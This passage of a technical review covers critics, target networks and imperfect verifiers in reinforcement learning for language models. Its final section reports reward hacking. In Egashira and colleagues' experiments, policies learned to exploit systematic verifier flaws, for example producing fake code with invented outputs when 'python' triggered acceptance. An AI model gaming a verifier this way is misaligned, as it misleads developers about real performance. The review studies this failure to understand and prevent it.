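B = 440/0.36 ≈ 1,222

With lighter bootstrapping (c = 0.95 and v = 400 for the critic), the crossover moves to a batch size of about 5,150. Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover batch size, which fits the later reversals on longer tasks.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula in the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. The formula's median error in HalfCheetah was 0.003. GRPO's noise scale in that task rose from 144 for 5-action episodes to 4,032 for 200-action episodes. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onward, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic added bias without reducing relative noise.

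The formula describes one update at a fixed policy. It can't predict where a whole run will end, for the same reason that the average update couldn't in the two-armed bandit. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation with gradient measurements across their language-model runs, where the optimiser also rescales the updates.

### A critic that starts out wrong

The critic's errors matter most when they are systematic. Yuan and colleagues traced their PPO run's failure to two such errors, the first of which predated training.

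Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both take an answer as input and output a number. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Its output therefore rises as an answer nears completion, even if the answer isn't improving. Each rise produces a positive residual, and GAE adds these up. With λ = 0.95, a spurious rise of 0.001 per token adds about 0.02 to the advantage of an early token in a long answer, but much less for a token near the end. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens got inflated advantages, and that the model's answers became much shorter as its scores fell. The verifier did not reward brevity, so they attributed the problem to the critic.

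To fix this, they trained the critic on answers from the starting policy before letting it influence any updates. The shortening then disappeared, which supports the diagnosis.

The second error arises during training if the critic learns from targets that use λ = 0.95. The final reward then has almost no effect on the targets for the early tokens of a long answer, which depend mostly on the critic's own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept 0.95 for the policy. In principle, the critic can tolerate the extra noise this adds because it is fitting a prediction, while the policy benefits from a steadier signal.

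With an 8,000-token limit, critic pretraining alone raised the score from 5.6 to 29.4 percent, and both changes together raised it to 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO. The larger gain in the paper's introduction, from 5.6 to 49.0, appears to compare runs with different length limits. In a separate test, scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The authors suspect overfitting caused the drop, though differences of this size on a small contest test could also be partly noise.

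Yang and colleagues used a similar warm-up for T1 and tracked the critic with explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R)

Here R is the reward the critic should predict and V is its prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. A negative value means that subtracting the prediction adds variance, which a baseline is meant to reduce.

Without a warm-up, the critic's explained variance began at −33.6, meaning its errors had almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. It stayed negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. With a warm-up, it was never negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks, rewards and starting policies, so the difference can't all be attributed to the warm-up.

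### Truncated answers and noisy questions

Training can still become unstable after a good start. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems that can arise even with a 30-step warm-up and 512 answers per batch.

The first involves answers that hit the length limit. Their rewards are a poor measure of the unfinished reasoning, so developers often leave these answers out of the policy's updates. Leaving them out of the critic's data as well changes what the policy learns to do.

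Suppose the policy finishes half of its answers, which receive an average reward of 0.8, while the truncated half receive nothing. The average over all answers is 0.4. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8, so a typical finished answer has an advantage of zero and the policy gets no credit for finishing. If the policy changes so that it finishes only a tenth of its answers but these average 0.9, the average over all answers falls from 0.4 to 0.09, even though the average over finished answers rises.

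Zhou and colleagues prove that training moves towards the first of these averages when both networks ignore truncated answers. Let F be the average reward of finished answers, M the average over all answers and P the probability of finishing. For an exact critic, and treating a whole answer as one action, the average updates are

- ∇F if both the policy and the critic ignore truncated answers
- ∇F + (F − M)∇log P if only the policy ignores them

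The extra term rewards finishing whenever finished answers do better than average. Its weight in the example is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The test used a 9-billion-parameter model and 200 coding problems. When truncated answers were filtered out of the data for both the policy and the critic, the score of finished answers improved, but the truncated share approached 100 percent. With no filtering, the reward repeatedly collapsed. Filtering only the policy's data worked best, although truncation still spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

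The second problem is that some questions produce much more variable rewards than others. For the critic's output layer, the average squared gradient on a question is proportional to

(prediction error)² + variance of the reward

If the critic's prediction is off by 0.1 on two questions whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, the sums of squared error and reward variance are 0.0125 and 0.26. The noisier question therefore has about 21 times the squared gradient. If the critic then learns both averages exactly, the ratio grows to 100. In a finite batch, the noisier question can therefore dominate the update once the critic is accurate.

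EasyPPO divides each question's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which makes the noise term the same for every question. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts and limits the size of each part's gradient, so that an extreme answer affects only its own part. Splitting the batch without correcting for noise made training less stable, because smaller parts average out less of the noise. In that test, the run collapsed and did not recover, whereas with one large batch its performance had dropped at that point but recovered.

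The full method had the best peak score on all three test tasks:

| Task | PPO | Best other method | EasyPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding with graded scores | 12.90 | 13.91 | 14.82 |
| Competition mathematics | 64.06 | 63.13 | 65.52 |
| Answering questions by search | 39.48 | 42.33 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO was the only method that didn't collapse on any task, but each method was run only once per task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding task with three runs each of EasyPPO and PPO with policy-only filtering. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the policy-only filtering runs did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if both methods were equally prone to collapse, two collapses among six runs would both be in the policy-only filtering group one time in five.

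EasyPPO also needs 16 or 32 answers per question to estimate the noise, so it loses one of the critic's main advantages over GRPO. The experiments compare it only with other critic-based methods.

### Fixing the recipe one part at a time

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) use only one answer per question. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should score nearly 100% on these problems, so a failure suggests a problem with the training procedure.

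Ordinary PPO collapsed even with λ = 1, which rules out bootstrapping as the cause. PPO usually limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20 percent, so a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, which limits the absolute change instead and so treats common and rare tokens alike. Training became stable, which suggests that researchers sometimes blame the critic for instability caused by a fault in the policy's update.

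Lowering λ to 0.99 brought the instability back, this time because of the critic, whose output layer could predict rewards well outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting the output to that range made training stable again. Using the final reward as the critic's target, as Yuan and colleagues had done, made training steadier and faster.

Another change was to drop the common practice of subtracting the batch's average advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. When the policy gets nearly everything right, advantages should shrink and the policy should stop changing, but the division prevents this. If the remaining advantages are mostly noise of around 0.01, it scales them up to around 1. Without this normalization, the model did about as well on the training problems and better on new ones.

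The full method, BPCO, also adapts λ to answer length. With two 30-billion-parameter models and about 40,000 mathematics problems, it outperformed a strong critic-based method and at least matched a group-based one. In one of the larger runs, the older critic-based method stopped improving on the test after 100 steps. BPCO can only be used when the range of possible rewards is known in advance. The comparisons used the same number of answers for each method but did not count the critic's extra computation.

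### Does a more accurate critic train a better policy?

Explained variance is useful for spotting a bad critic, but a high value can be misleading. Qi and colleagues saw it approach 1 while training was unstable, because they measured it against a bootstrapped target, which contained the critic's own earlier predictions. Those predictions are easy for the critic to match even when they are wrong. Measuring against the actual final reward removes this problem.

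Explained variance doesn't measure how good the policy is. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparison runs, it came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a collapsed policy's rewards are easier to predict.

Better predictions may also fail to improve a healthy run. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a critic with access to the reference solution explained 97 percent of the variance at the last token, compared with 53 percent for one without it, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems. In smaller runs before T1, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate, and its explained variance turned positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and their all-or-nothing rewards were the bottleneck. A critic learns to predict the verifier's score, so even a perfect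 critic can't reveal partial progress that the verifier ignores or correct an error in the answer key.

Shan and colleagues offer the best evidence that accuracy can still matter. They argue that an ordinary critic can do too little computation because it must judge a partial answer in one pass through the network. Results from complexity theory suggest that some of these predictions need more sequential steps than one pass allows, however large the network. Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

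A critic's estimates also have to fit the particular model it is judging, because a strong model may recover from a mistake that a weak one can't. GPT-5, prompted to act as the critic, had a mean squared error of 0.129, while a much smaller model trained on the policy's actual results reached 0.051. The generative critic's error fell with model size and varied less between seeds. Its error was 20 percent lower than an ordinary critic's on the training distribution and about 50 percent lower on unfamiliar problems from a harder contest.

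Policies trained with it averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.2 for GRPO. It also did better in repeated runs. However, most of the gain came from two small contest sets, and each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

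## A slow copy of the learner as its own reference: target networks and twin critics

A critic for a language model can learn from the final reward alone, because every answer ends and gets a score. But Q-learning, an older method used mostly for games and robots, learns partly from its own predictions. Engineers usually stabilize it with internal arbiters, such as an out-of-date copy of the network or a second network trained on the same data.

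Q-learning trains a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The policy mostly takes whichever action has the highest Q. If Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, this converges as long as the learner keeps trying everything and its step sizes shrink suitably. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update to one prediction can also move the target it was aiming at.

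van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, study the three ingredients that together can make the predictions grow without limit. These are shared parameters, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected.

### Divergence with a single weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised an example with two states and one weight, w. The first state has the feature 1 and leads to the second, which has the feature 2, so the predicted values are w and 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0 and the correct weight is w = 0.

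Suppose the learner updates only the first state, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the prediction is w, so each step adds 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 0.08w. The weight therefore grows by 8 percent a step and, starting from 1, passes 2,000 within 100 steps.

Updates to the second state would correct this. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state leads back to itself. Its target is 1.8w and its prediction is 2w, so each update there shrinks w by 4 percent, and two such updates slightly outweigh one update to the first state. A learner that followed the process would spend nearly all its time in the second state and converge. It can diverge only if the second state appears too rarely in the data.

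A target network is a copy of the learner that supplies the targets and stays frozen between refreshes. If the copy's weight is 1, the target for the first state stays at 1.8 however much w changes, and w comes within 0.0001 of it after 100 steps. When the copy then takes on this new weight, the target becomes 3.24, and w settles there. The weight grows 1.8-fold at every refresh.

With a refresh every 100 steps, w reaches about 357 after 1,000 steps, compared with more than 10^33 without the copy. The copy slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Many algorithms instead blend a small fraction of the current weights into the copy at every step. With a fraction of 0.005, w would still grow by about 0.4 percent a step.

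Freezing the target turns learning into a series of ordinary fitting problems, each of which is stable. Whether the series converges depends on whether each fit ends closer to the right answer than the last. Here each fit ends 1.8 times further away, so the series diverges. Q-learning also diverges on Baird's counterexample, another small problem, but *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) found that adding a target network made it converge there.

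### What a proof has to add

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for linear predictions, but only with several additions to the basic method. In their theorem on predicting the value of a fixed policy, the main conditions are:

- The copy's step size shrinks faster than the learner's, just as the actor's shrinks faster than the critic's in Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof.
- A ridge penalty pulls the learner's weights towards zero.
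- The features are small enough relative to that penalty.
- Two caps limit the size of the weights, one on what the copy receives and one on the copy itself. They can be loose enough that they rarely bind.
- The policy that collects the data keeps visiting every state and action.

Much of the stability comes from the penalty. With a penalty of strength η, the weight w in the two-state example settles at 1.8/(1 + η) times the copy's weight. If η = 1, this factor is 0.9, so w shrinks by 10 percent at each refresh and converges to the correct value of zero.

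The penalty looks better than it is in that example because zero happens to be the right answer. Consider a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, its true value is 10. With η = 1, the learned value solves w = (1 + 0.9w)/2, which gives about 0.91. The penalty has in effect halved both the reward and the discount factor. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) make this objection to Zhang and colleagues' method in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, arguing that it converges by implicitly solving a problem with a much smaller discount factor.

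The penalty does let Zhang and colleagues bound the fixed point's error, which can otherwise be arbitrarily large when the data come from a policy far from the one being evaluated.

Chen and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit of ±1/(1 − γ) on the copy's predictions, since no true value can lie outside that range if rewards are between 0 and 1. They prove that a target network with this truncation keeps linear Q-learning stable, and that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². But the guarantee leaves an extra error term, which depends on how well the features can represent the targets and is scaled by 1/(1 − γ).

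That extra error can be large. In the two-state example the cut-off is 10, so the target can't exceed 0.9 × 10 = 9. The weight goes from 1 to 1.8, 3.24, 5.83 and then 9, where it stays. Training has converged, on a prediction of 9 for a state worth nothing. (The example breaks the theorem's condition on exploration, but it shows what truncation does by itself.)

The theory of target updates without penalties or cut-offs is still incomplete. Even for linear Q-learning, standard theory doesn't fully explain why they stabilize training, according to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026).

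### What the copy did in Atari games

The target network became standard after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, to play Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN also has a replay memory, which stores past experience and draws random samples from it for training. This stops a run of similar moments from dominating the updates. They tested both parts on five games:

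| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

The target network raised the score in every game, with or without replay. With replay, the gain ranged from 21 percent in Enduro to 252 percent in Seaquest. Replay mattered more than the target network in every game except Seaquest, and in Breakout a target network without replay achieved almost nothing. Each score is the best average from any evaluation during 10 million frames of training, so the table is better evidence that the target network helps the learner play well than that it prevents divergence.

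Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for divergence by running 336 versions of DQN on 57 games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any prediction did. This happened in 61 percent of runs with plain Q-learning. The two variants that took their target values from a slow copy were the most stable, and one of them, double Q-learning, had soft divergence in about 10 percent of runs.

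No run diverged without limit, but predictions often exceeded a million before returning to plausible values. If the learner in the two-state example can also adjust an offset to the features, its predictions similarly explode and then converge to zero. The example with a single weight may therefore be a poor guide to large networks, which have many more ways to correct themselves. Still, agents tended to play worse in runs with unrealistic predictions.

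Using more real rewards before bootstrapping also helped. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94 percent of runs when the target contained one real reward followed by a prediction, and in 21 percent when it contained ten. The best-scoring configuration in the experiment used ten-step targets and no target network. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames, but the result suggests that a target network matters most when the learner relies heavily on its own predictions.

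### Taking the best of several noisy guesses

The maximum in the Q-learning target is another source of instability. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 unless both are −1, so it averages 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The maximum is therefore too high on average, even though each estimate is right on average.

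Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If every state has this problem and there are no rewards, the average prediction b settles at 4.5, the solution to b = 0.9 × (b + 0.5). *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that such overestimates were common in Atari games and more severe than researchers had realized.

Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the example, choosing with the first set favors actions whose errors in that set are positive. The second set is independent, so its errors don't affect the choice, and its estimate for the chosen action averages 0.

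Double DQN approximates this without training another network. The current network chooses the action, and the target network estimates its value. This improved scores on Atari, but the target network is a past version of the current one and shares many of its errors. If the two made identical errors, the average would return to 0.5.

Van Hasselt and colleagues separated Double DQN's correction of overestimation from the benefit of a frozen target by swapping the two networks' roles, so that the copy chose the action and the current network valued it. This kept most of the protection against overestimation, but the learner now bootstrapped from a moving network. Soft divergence still fell from 61 to 33 percent, so correcting overestimation helped even without a frozen target.

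Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) show in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the remaining overestimation matters. They explicitly trained two Q-functions, and their method outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, with less overestimation. Even with a second Q-function, the method still used target networks. To keep training stable, they had to refresh these copies less often and make fewer updates per unit of new experience.

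Robots need a different version because a joint can move by any amount, so the learner can't compare every action. Instead, an actor network proposes an action, and training adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly. This pushes the actor towards actions the critic overestimates, much as taking the maximum does. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) found that Double DQN's remedy was ineffective in this setting. The paper's method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two predictions as the target for both. TD3 also adds a little noise to the action in the target. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this stops the actor from exploiting narrow peaks in the critic's predictions.

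Taking the smaller prediction replaces overestimation with underestimation. In the example with two worthless actions, the first critic's estimate for its preferred action is +1 three times in four. An independent second critic's estimate for that action is +1 half the time, so the smaller estimate is +1 with probability 3/8 and −1 with probability 5/8. The average is −0.25. Bootstrapping with a discount factor of 0.9 would turn this into a prediction of −2.25.

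Underestimation is usually the safer error, because the actor avoids actions that the critics underrate and so doesn't build on the mistake. But the actor may also avoid good actions that it has rarely tried. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) is one of several attempts to correct TD3's underestimation. The second critic also can't help with an error that both critics share, which limits its value when they learn from the same data.

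### How old should the copy be?

A slow copy gives steady targets, but they are out of date. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) treats the choice of time between refreshes as a trade-off between bias and variance, and suggests refreshing the copy once the learner has fitted the current target closely enough, rather than on a fixed schedule. In the two-state example, w covers 41 percent of the distance to its target in 5 steps and 99 percent in 44, so steps beyond the 44th at the same target would add little.

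Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how stale the frozen copy gets when DQN trains on four simplified Atari games. In 97.8 percent of snapshots, the current network was already closer than the frozen copy to the network that would be copied at the next refresh. An update towards a stale target may therefore be undone soon afterwards.

Their remedy still takes its targets from the copy but uses the current network to check them. The learner draws more samples than it needs and trains on those for which the two networks give updates most similar in size and direction. On ten Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38 percent and added less than 4 percent to the running time. This result also relies on peak scores, which are weak evidence about stability.

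### Doing without the copy

Some newer methods stabilize the network itself. Layer normalization rescales a layer's outputs for each input, so that no input can produce unusually large features. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that layer normalization can make learning converge without a target network, given a wide enough network and a small penalty on the weights.

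A one-weight version shows why. Let a be the feature of the state being updated and b the feature of the next state. With no rewards, an update changes w in proportion to

γab − a²

In the two-state example, a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w grows. If normalization keeps b at or below 1, the expression can't exceed γ²/4 for any a, which is about 0.2 when γ = 0.9. A penalty slightly stronger than that makes the total negative, whichever states the data cover. Without normalization, the expression would have no such ceiling, so the penalty would have to grow with the features.

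Gallici and colleagues note that the predictions may still be wrong after learning converges, and that a strong penalty pulls them towards zero. In their experiments, only Baird's counterexample needed the penalty, and even there layer normalization did most of the stabilizing.

Their algorithm, PQN, drops both the target network and the large replay memory, and gathers fresh data from many copies of the game in parallel. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. With 400 million frames per game, it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate extension of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the time. However, PQN's targets also contain several real rewards, and it did much worse when they contained only one. Normalization is therefore not the only reason PQN can do without a target network.

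*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner comparison on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per method. DDPG, the actor-critic method on which TD3 builds, learned none of the tasks without its target networks. When layer normalization was added, it trained stably without them but did worse on average than the original DDPG.

The better solution was a form of batch normalization, which rescales features using their average over a batch of samples. The critic's inputs pair current states with old actions from the replay memory, and next states with new actions from the actor. Normalizing the two sets separately would subtract different averages when computing the prediction and its target, so Bhatt and colleagues normalized them together. With this change, DDPG outperformed its original version on all four tasks. TD3 did not work reliably with the same change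 until they also averaged the statistics over many batches.

CrossQ, the later version of this method, learns from fewer samples than many methods with target networks, but *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found it sensitive to tuning on DeepMind Control, another set of simulated robot tasks. Normalizing the weights as well as the features stabilized it and allowed more updates per step of experience. In *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025), replacing the target network with batch normalization sped up early learning on a walking task but left final performance about the same.

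Pleiss and colleagues still describe target networks as the standard choice for methods that learn values in this way. The copy is easiest to remove when the layers are well normalized and the targets contain several real rewards. There is still good reason to keep it when a learner bootstraps after one step from old data without normalization.

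## Verifiers with known errors: when mistakes slow training and when they ruin it

Target networks and twin critics stabilize a learner's predictions, but they don't correct errors in the reward. When a language model learns mathematics or programming, the reward usually comes from a verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. Some mistakes only slow training while others ruin it, and the verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of which will happen.

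### How much of the signal gets through

Let f be the verifier's false-positive rate among wrong answers and n its false-negative rate among correct ones. A wrong answer then earns f on average, and a correct one earns 1 − n. If r is the true reward, either 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

expected reward = f + (1 − f − n) × r = f + J × r

Every answer gets the f, so comparing answers within a group removes it. What remains is the true reward multiplied by J.

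For example, f = 0.2 and n = 0.3 give J = 0.5. If 40 percent of the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. On average, a correct answer's reward is 0.3 above this, compared with 0.6 under a perfect verifier, and a wrong answer's is 0.2 below it instead of 0.4. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors can change. Here it is 0.49 with or without errors, so the average advantages are exactly halved.

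Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two real verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this scaling does over a whole GRPO run. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

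−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and accuracy approaches 100 percent.
- If J is zero, training has no direction and accuracy only drifts.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

On this account, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate", training with a verifier with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but reaches the same result.

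The prediction assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct, that steps are small, and that there is no KL penalty. The policy must also sometimes produce a correct answer, because training can only strengthen answers the policy samples. With a KL penalty, accuracy settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so longer training no longer makes up for the verifier's errors.

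To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
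| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model solved about 12.8 percent before training, so the direction of change matches the prediction. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so the claim about the endpoint remains untested.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which the formula may explain. At 13 percent accuracy, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so J/σ is more than twice as large with only false negatives. Once the policy is right more than half the time, J/σ is larger with only false positives.

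This might help explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite. In that study, false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives when two small Qwen models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models may have been right more often at the start, but differences in task and model size could also explain the result.

The same study tried to make up for verifier errors by sampling more answers per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and the returns diminished sharply. Extra answers make the estimate of the update more precise, but the update is still scaled by J. Rad and colleagues' prediction is about longer training, so this result limits the prediction's practical use but doesn't refute it.

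### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Policies can tolerate many such errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when trained on clean rewards. It didn't learn when 50 percent of questions had reversed rewards, which makes J zero. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

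Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on short Python tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. They randomly chose groups of 16 answers and reversed every test result in those groups. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean runs for reversal rates up to 20 percent, and 2 points lower at 30 percent. The best score in each run fell by about 8 points at 40 percent and 30 points at 50 percent. The small differences are uncertain because there were only three to six runs per setting and 90 test problems. At 20 percent, the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

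Reversing a whole group does little harm because it changes the sign of every advantage A and nothing else. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At a 20 percent error rate, this is 0.6A, which still has the same sign as A. The experiment also redrew the errors each time a question came up, so no question kept the same error throughout training.

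Errors on single answers can do more damage, because they can rank a wrong answer above a correct one in the same group. In tests by Plesner and colleagues, the best score averaged 0.900 without errors. At a 10 percent error rate, it averaged 0.891 when they reversed results for whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed them for single answers, though the last figure comes from only two runs.

They also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but a larger share of what the small one accepted was wrong. Each verifier was tested in only one run, and the experiment doesn't show whether the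 policy found a specific loophole. Still, random reversals at moderate rates had not produced this pattern of rising rewards and falling performance.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a particular word. The policy can learn to give answers with that property or avoid them, which changes the error rate during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right afterwards.

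| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
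| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 percent right. Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo still fell well short of the score it reached without verifier errors when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The last three errors, all systematic false positives, caused two plateaus and a collapse.

Accepting near misses caused a plateau because both models soon learned to get close. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. In most groups, every answer then got the same reward, which left almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models started their answers with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, but improving no longer raised their reward.

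With "python" as the trigger, the models learned to answer with something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one example, the program was a reasonable translation of the sum, but the output was about −33, when the correct answer is 79.637.

J doesn't predict this collapse. The verifier accepts every correct answer, so n = 0 and J = 1 − f, which can't fall below zero. Suppose a tenth of the policy's answers are code-like and always wrong, and the rest use ordinary working that is right 20 percent of the time. Of every 100 answers, 82 are wrong and the verifier accepts 10 of those, so J is about 0.88. But a code-like answer always earns 1, while ordinary working earns 0.2 on average, so training favors the code-like answers even though they are always wrong. The rule about the sign of J fails here because it assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong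 answer.

Ordinary working also improves during training, which reduces the trigger's appeal. The outcome therefore depends partly on how often the policy produces the trigger at the start, and partly on how good the answers containing it are. Egashira and colleagues measure the second factor with conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A* over all answers that contain trigger t

Here A* is the advantage an answer would have under a perfect verifier. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has A* = +1 and each wrong answer has A* = −1. A phrase that occurs only in the two wrong answers has C = −1, and a phrase that occurs in one correct and one wrong answer has C = 0.

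To see how well this explains the outcomes, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | C | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

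Phrases that tend to accompany correct work caused plateaus, even when they were rare, because they spread along with the correct work. Phrases that accompany bad work were harmless when they were rare enough, because the policy learned to answer correctly without them, but they caused collapse when they were more common. In the run with the phrase "reason step by", which comes from the model's instructions, the policy ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. At the start of that run, the verifier accepted fewer than one wrong answer in six.

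Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because calculating it requires true rewards for a sample of answers and someone who already suspects the trigger. The same flaw can also affect different policies differently. An instruction-tuned version of a small Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect. But accepting near misses, which had only caused plateaus in the other two models, made this one collapse at every tolerance except the tightest.

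A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a less accurate policy. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the correct value, or only below it, the verifier made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to answer too high or too low, whereas a symmetric one is still centered on the correct value.

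Making the error less consistent helped a great deal. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policy did not learn to exploit the trigger and training was almost normal. A correct answer still earned 1 every time, so it earned more on average than a wrong answer containing "python".

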